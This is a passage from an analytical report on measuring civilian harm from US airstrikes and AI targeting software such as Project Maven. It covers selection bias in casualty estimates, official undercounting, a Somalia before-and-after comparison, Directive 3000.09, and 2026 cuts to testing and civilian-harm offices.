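The range of 12 to 28 also assumes that strikes go wrong independently. If a shared fault produces a correlation of 0.03 between failures, the same value as in the simulated campaign of 1,000 strikes, the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to about 16, and a total of 48 would be unusual but not extraordinary.

### Strikes that never happened

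Staff can check predictions only against strikes that were carried out, and commanders mostly carry out those with low estimates of civilian harm. This makes a prediction method look more optimistic than it is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed strikes, half have a true 2 percent risk of civilian harm and half have a true 20 percent risk. Staff put one in five of each kind into the wrong group, and the commander approves every strike rated at 2 percent. The approved strikes then include 400 with a 2 percent risk and 100 with a 20 percent risk, so about 5.6 percent of them would be expected to harm civilians, even though the overestimates and underestimates balance across all 1,000 proposals.

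| Staff's rating | Proposed strikes | Harmful strikes predicted | Harmful strikes in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, carried out | 500 | 10 | 28 |
| 20%, refused | 500 | 100 | 82, had they gone ahead |
| All proposals | 1,000 | 110 | 110 |

The estimates are exactly right on average across all the proposals. Investigators see only the top row, the approved strikes, where harm was nearly three times the prediction because this group contains the dangerous strikes that staff had mistaken for safe ones. Correcting the estimates for this group is right, since these are the strikes that kill people. But if staff multiplied every estimate by 2.8, they would rate the refused strikes at 56 percent, when the true figure is about 16 percent.

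The missing results also conceal what is lost through caution. In this example, 418 of the 500 refused strikes would have harmed nobody. Deptula complains about this kind of loss, which no investigation of bomb sites could reveal.

Staff can recover some of this information without carrying out a strike. For a sample of refused strikes, they can use a drone to watch the site at the planned hour and count the people there, and analysts can find out later what the building was. This would test the identification of the target and part of the predicted headcount, but not the predicted blast damage. Staff can make the same checks for strikes that a crew cancelled in the last minutes.

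### Official counts and investigations on the ground

Official counts are much lower than outside ones in every campaign where both exist in detail. In the war against Islamic State, the American-led Coalition has acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300. For Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths in 37 incidents, of which US forces have confirmed five.

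Airwars works largely from local reports, some of which may be false or blame the wrong air force. Lewis and his co-author accept that outside estimates can be too high, just as official ones can be too low. But overcounting by Airwars can't explain the whole gap between its figures and the Coalition's. Even if the true death toll of the war against Islamic State were half of Airwars' minimum, the Coalition would have found only one death in three.

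Investigators who visit strike sites get a more accurate picture of civilian deaths. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 sites in northern Iraq for a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation. They found that one in five of the Coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the Coalition acknowledged. They wrote that the campaign "may be the least transparent war in recent American history". Their sites were not a random sample of the whole campaign, so the rate elsewhere may have been lower, but it is very unlikely to have been 31 times lower.

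The Pentagon later released more than a thousand of its own casualty assessments from that war to The New York Times, and Airwars researchers have been coding them. Khan took the files to more than 100 casualty sites and reported in 2021 that the military had blamed misidentification in only 4 percent of cases. At the sites she visited, she found that it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and that these accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

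The official result of a strike can stay wrong for a long time. The day after a drone strike near the Somali town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, Africa Command announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. It took the command a year to admit that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). An account on the Pulitzer Center's website (2023) names them as Luul and Mariam. Anyone who had checked the pre-strike estimate against the official result in 2018 would have recorded no civilian deaths.

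Many reports of civilian casualties are never resolved. Human Rights First's *Pentagon Civilian Casualties Report Contains Glaring Gaps* (2018) found that the Pentagon still had 450 reports from 2017 to assess five months into 2018. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that Africa Command tracked seven reports from the first half of 2019, covering at least 18 civilians killed or wounded, but it acknowledged none of them. A 2020 study cited by the Rainforest Journalism Fund found that most incidents since the attacks of September 2001 had not been investigated. Recording these unresolved cases as zero casualties will make almost any pre-strike estimate look accurate.

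Lewis told PBS that the military says it does not gather more evidence itself because it has no resources for the work and because the work exposes its troops to more danger. He suggested combining the military's video and intelligence with what outside groups learn from residents, which would cost little and give each side information it lacks.

### The case for recalibrating American estimates

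None of these studies compares the estimate for each strike with its result. A study for the Joint Staff called for such a comparison in 2010, and Lewis and his co-author repeated the call in 2018, writing that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". By early 2021 the Pentagon had still released nothing on how well its DCiDE software helps reduce civilian casualties. Lewis told Defense Daily, when asked about that, that "we don't really have an answer".

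Lewis and his co-author argue that recalibrating casualty estimates could help both sides of the usual dispute. Commanders could carry out strikes they now refuse because the estimates are too high, and staff could correct estimates that are too low before more civilians die. Lewis thinks estimates are systematically too low for strikes on buildings, which keep causing casualties that nobody anticipated when approving them.

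Suppose the 400 strikes consist of 200 on vehicles in open country and 200 on buildings, all rated at 5 percent. Investigators record harm in 4 of the vehicle strikes (2 percent) and 44 of the building strikes (22 percent). Staff who treated these records as complete would lower the estimate for vehicles and more than quadruple the one for buildings. But if investigators found only half of the harm, the true rates were 4 percent for vehicles, close to the original estimate, and 44 percent for buildings.

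So a force has to improve its counts before using them to lower any estimate. Lewis and his co-author warn of a vicious cycle in which low counts after strikes lead to low estimates before the next ones. Just Security's *Legal Implications of the Defect in Pentagon's Civilian Casualty Assessments* argues that years of undercounting can also distort a commander's legal judgement of proportionality, even if everyone involved is honest.

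Their 2018 article also proposed using Project Maven to improve collateral damage estimates. The military, they wrote, tends to put more resources into identifying combatants than into learning where civilians are. Machine learning could look for patterns in thousands of past strikes, but a model trained on the official counts would reproduce the undercounting.

### Somalia before and after Maven

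*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to determine from outside the military how Maven affected civilian harm. The analysis, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

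| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike. The share of harmful strikes rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but this may be due to chance, which would produce a gap that large roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

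There is also some doubt about which strikes were American. Hiiraan Online earlier objected that the US role in some entries in Airwars' Somalia data was inferred from general references to "international partners".

The bigger obstacle is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also increased its use of private contractors. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, a high-level Somali security official said there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

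Looser rules alone could have produced these figures. Suppose the 64 strikes that met the old standard would have gone ahead anyway, with harm in one out of seven, and the new rules permitted another 89 strikes on weaker evidence, with harm in one out of four. That makes about 31 harmful strikes out of 153, or one in five, which is close to what Airwars found. The result would be the same if Maven had found the 89 targets and the rules had made no difference, or if Maven had prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

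According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi acknowledges in the article that other factors contributed and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Shabibi also points out that a rise in strikes fits Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster. The safest conclusion is that the Somalia figures don't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer for civilians, and don't establish that it made them more dangerous.

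Maven's early test results don't settle the question either. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Manson's book, the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. But engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so Somalia was not new terrain for them. Asked about the analysis, Palantir replied that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

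### Which strikes used AI

The Pentagon rarely discloses whether software helped to find a target. The public learned of Maven's role in the 2019 attack on Barakat's vehicle near Barisha seven years later, from Manson's book. Until then, researchers comparing strikes with and without such software could not have known which group this one belonged in. The strike's result is also disputed. The Pentagon rejected Barakat's claim and kept its second review secret, so an official data set would list no civilian casualties, while one based on NPR's interviews would list two dead and one wounded.

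Even after announcing that AI helped to identify targets for a set of strikes, a military may not know whether it was used in a particular one. On one night in February 2024, US aircraft carried out 85 strikes on Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the targets. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military could not say whether it had used AI in that strike, and The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) quotes Central Command as later saying that it "did not know".

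The official civilian death toll changed too. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that a military report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died. A Pentagon report the following July confirmed one death. If Central Command is right that it doesn't know what role the software played, disclosure alone can't fix the problem, because nobody recorded that role.

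Members of Congress have had the same difficulty with the strike on a school in Minab. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, days after 46 Democratic senators sent a similar request. The lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation later that month, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

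### What a sound comparison would need

For every strike, not only those that led to complaints, the Pentagon would have to release the time, place, weapon, type of target, rules in force, rank of the approving officer and the estimate made beforehand. It would also have to state what the software did and its version. It would have to record the result using at least three categories: harm, no harm found after an investigation, and not investigated.

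The most important details for outside groups are the place and time of each strike, which they need to match it with what residents saw. The Pentagon stopped publishing these details for Syria in late 2018, which made it far more difficult, if not impossible, for outside groups to document casualties accurately, according to The Cipher Brief. Some secrecy is reasonable during a campaign, since the enemy could use the data to learn which disguises work. Delaying publication by a year or two would remove much of that risk, and auditors with security clearance could examine any data that stays secret.

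Researchers would then need to compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules. The most practical way to do this is to stagger the software's introduction. If half of the units in a campaign receive it six months before the others, the later units show how much harm would have changed anyway. If a second part of Somalia had gone through the same loosening of the rules without Maven, and the share of strikes causing harm there had also risen from one in seven to one in five, there would be little reason to attribute the increase to the software. Researchers would have to compare total deaths as well as deaths per strike.

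Researchers need about 600 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 14 and 20 percent. If investigators miss half of the harm in both groups, the number rises to about 1,350 per group. If they miss more of it in one group than in the other, for instance because drones stay longer over targets that the software found, they could measure a difference that doesn't exist.

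The Iran campaign included more than enough strikes to study, but almost none made without AI support that could serve as a comparison group. Brian Hudson, in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that an algorithm found the target, or only that an analyst looked at a known target on Maven's map. If the Pentagon has kept records that separate those uses, researchers could still compare the targets that software proposed with those that people found.

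## Who builds and tests these tools, and why they lag behind targeting software

Keeping such records is a job for the Pentagon, where several offices share the work of predicting and checking the effects of strikes. Their published duties cover weapons, software tests and civilian harm separately, and none of those duties includes combining a targeting algorithm's error rate with the collateral damage estimate for a strike.

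### Who has to do what

| Task | Who is responsible | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-effect data | Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, overseen by the operational test office, DOT&E | Measure what weapons do and supply planners with software |
| Rules for collateral damage estimation | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Set the estimation method and the rules for no-strike lists |
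| Testing of AI systems | The developmental test office, then DOT&E and the services' own test agencies | Guide tests during development, then test major systems in realistic conditions |
| Policy on civilian harm | Deputy under secretary for policy | Write the policy and oversee compliance |
| Research on civilian harm | Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, set up by the Army | Provide analysis and training |

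Congress wrote the last two duties into law. The policy must provide for identifying the causes of civilian casualties and sharing lessons that reduce them, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. The Department of Defense instruction *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) assigns this work. If estimates for strikes on buildings keep coming out too low, as Larry Lewis suspects, finding out why falls within the legal duty. But the official who has that duty doesn't control the estimation method, so any correction needs the Joint Staff's cooperation.

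### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

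Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both allow appropriate human judgment and pass realistic tests, and testers must recheck them after software changes. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the latest revision of the rules added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

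It is unclear whether the directive covers software that only recommends targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons with software that finds or ranks potential targets for the operator, so it covers a drone whose camera marks tanks on a screen. But Maven runs in headquarters and isn't part of any one weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where the directive would place AI that offers commanders courses of action. The test rules could therefore apply to a recognition model in a drone but not to the same model in a headquarters, where its errors could affect many more strikes.

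A weapon can also become autonomous without any change to its software. Just Security describes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although its maker said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack. The drone would become an autonomous weapon if a force stopped requiring the operator's decision.

It can even be unclear which targets the operator chose. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security gives the example of tanks that scatter during the 20 minutes a drone swarm needs to reach them. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks, nobody has confirmed that those tanks belonged to the formation the commander approved.

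### Legal reviews of new weapons

Lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party but requires such reviews as a matter of policy. Its lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can aim it at a specific military target. They can approve a weapon without knowing how often its software would be wrong in a particular city. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only gives advice is a means or method of warfare.

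The Pentagon is shortening some of these reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on weapons against drones. Lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Errors with these weapons endanger fewer civilians than errors in bombing buildings, so fast reviews may be reasonable. If the Pentagon applied the rule on repeat reviews to targeting software, it would have to decide whether overnight retraining is a material change.

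### Revisions in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the memorandum, dates it to 5 June in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the update was due by 3 September. No update appears to have become public by early December.

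The same memorandum orders more testing. The Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI. The memorandum allows the same time for revising procurement so that agencies get new models quickly. It also sets a demanding standard for robustness, which includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. However, officials will publish the methods only "where appropriate", and a planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

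The Joint Staff also revised its targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60*, in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest available to the public. Bloomberg reviewed the April text, which is unclassified but unpublished. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm, but outsiders can't check this claim.

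O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to put strong safeguards into the bill. A rule about who decides is worth having, but it wouldn't by itself show that person how often the software is wrong.

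### Staff and money since 2025

The Pentagon's inspector general found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm and partly completed the other four. That month two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, officials wanted to eliminate or sharply reduce major parts of it, including the Civilian Protection Center. In May the department sent Congress a proposal to repeal legislation on reducing civilian harm.

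Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the work had largely stopped. Offices ended funding for a civilian-harm data platform that was on track to open in October 2025. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the center lost staff and leaders. An official at one command said the command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

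The Intercept (2026) reported that on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the top commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

The testing offices have also lost staff or failed to hire them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, arguing that some of its work was redundant. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the small division that teaches the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI.

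| Office | Earlier number of staff | Later number |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | 94 | 46 |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Responsible AI Division | 10 posts authorised in 2023 | 3 posts filled in February 2026 |

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's findings. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, or over 100 for each filled post in the division. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and a sample of ten can't represent all 300. Still, officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system probably haven't budgeted for monitoring.

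The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the understaffing but had not acted on it by 22 October. In response to the inspector general, the under secretary for policy said reviews were under way and rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that defunding the programme was already illegal. In a July letter to Hegseth, quoted by The Intercept, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers called the cuts "potentially in violation of federal law". The inspector general found only that the department "may not comply" with the policy that the law requires. A former chief of harm assessments at the center called the report a "whitewash".

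### The case for speed and human approval

In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That month's AI strategy called for an "AI-first" force and set a target of fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The White House says that rivals use AI with little regard for human oversight, that AI can make strikes more precise, and that commanders remain accountable for its use.

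The department responds to fears about errors by saying that a person approves every strike. An official told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official's statement is compatible with the April doctrine, which describes a possible future in which people would monitor actions that AI had started. But the statement gives no assurance about that future.

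Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September argued that human approval is not enough even now. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She has a point, since a reviewer who accepts every flag without checking it is still a human in the loop. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that autonomy shouldn't be the only concern. He also wanted to know how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

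The argument for speed is stronger, since delay can lead to deaths on both sides, but some evaluation is quick. At two hours per nomination, 25 analysts could recheck 100 nominations for a shared fault in one eight-hour shift. A department that can give its lawyers ten days to review a weapon could set a similar deadline for measuring an error rate.

### Explanations for the lag

Secrecy partly explains why these tools appear to outsiders to lag behind targeting software. The armed forces may have unpublished error rates and simulations, and they have good reason to hide weaknesses from an enemy. But the inspector general and GAO, which have far better access than the public, found unfilled posts, an abandoned data platform and officials who didn't know about monitoring. Secrecy wouldn't cause those problems or make the department stop paying for a good evaluation system.

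Vendors also control much of the information testers want. GAO notes that industry leads AI development and reportedly invested more than $250 billion in it in 2024. Government testers may not know what data a company used to train its model, or when it changed the model. The June memorandum is meant to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an essential AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would solve part of the problem by helping testers know when to test again.

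Its stronger measures protect the government's freedom to use AI. Nguyen and Horowitz, fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, explain that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. Observers connect this rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which was partly about the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. By October a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline listed with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Winning that dispute gives the Pentagon more control over its suppliers, but it doesn't establish the tools' error rate. Testers can measure that without knowing a vendor's secrets. Governments are also responsible for collecting the missing headcounts and strike results.

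Money and deadlines explain more of the lag. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion. The new ceiling is about 330 times the $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems' work on DARPA's battlefield red team. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon may not spend up to the ceiling, and one research contract is a small part of all testing. However, the duties the Pentagon assigns also favour targeting software. Its Super Intelligence Office, which supports Maven, has the job of getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale", according to the office's announcement carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026).

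Plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in September 2026, also put fielding first. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists dates for guidance to the services, talks with Congress, the choice of a commander and initial operations by October 2027, but describes no testing milestones. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own operational test authority. Users should take part in tests because they know the conditions in which they fight. But a command with a deadline for fielding a weapon has a reason to accept weak results, and DOT&E now has fewer staff to check them.

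The lag began before the cuts, so the cuts can't fully explain it. In 2010, the Joint Staff's study called for calibrating casualty estimates. Under the Biden administration, 15 parts of the department struggled to hire qualified civilian-harm staff, and the steering committee didn't assign offices to the plan's actions until December 2024, more than two years after the plan came out. According to Just Security, many of the inspector general's findings match earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

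There is also no agreed standard that a programme has to meet. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the responsible AI guidelines come from a memo and are not a department instruction. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com article, reported an earlier GAO finding that the services' testing policies generally did not go further than department-wide policy in reflecting leading practices. A standard could specify how many nominations testers must check, in which conditions, and what share may be wrong. But a force can count wrong nominations before anyone agrees how many are acceptable, and the more basic problem is that no office has to count them before a commander uses the software.

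### Britain, the Netherlands and NATO

Allies have narrowed some of these gaps in policy. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, covers AI across its armed forces, not only in weapons, so it applies more clearly to decision-support software than Directive 3000.09 does. Riskier projects need approval from more senior officials. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain also has a treaty duty to review new weapons. But JSP 936 mostly regulates how teams manage risk and doesn't give commanders an error rate for a particular strike.

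Smaller allies can depend heavily on American estimates, as the Netherlands did when its F-16s struck the car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, in 2015. An independent Dutch commission concluded in 2025 that the country had relied too heavily on its coalition partners' information and had too little of its own to judge the risk to civilians. An ally that uses another country's targeting software and casualty estimates may have no independent way to notice a mistake in either.

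NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed, and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history. It had started work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and aimed to finish within the year. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide AI testing system as something to build. NATO also found it easier to buy targeting software than to set up a common way of testing it, even though it did not have Hegseth's staff cuts.
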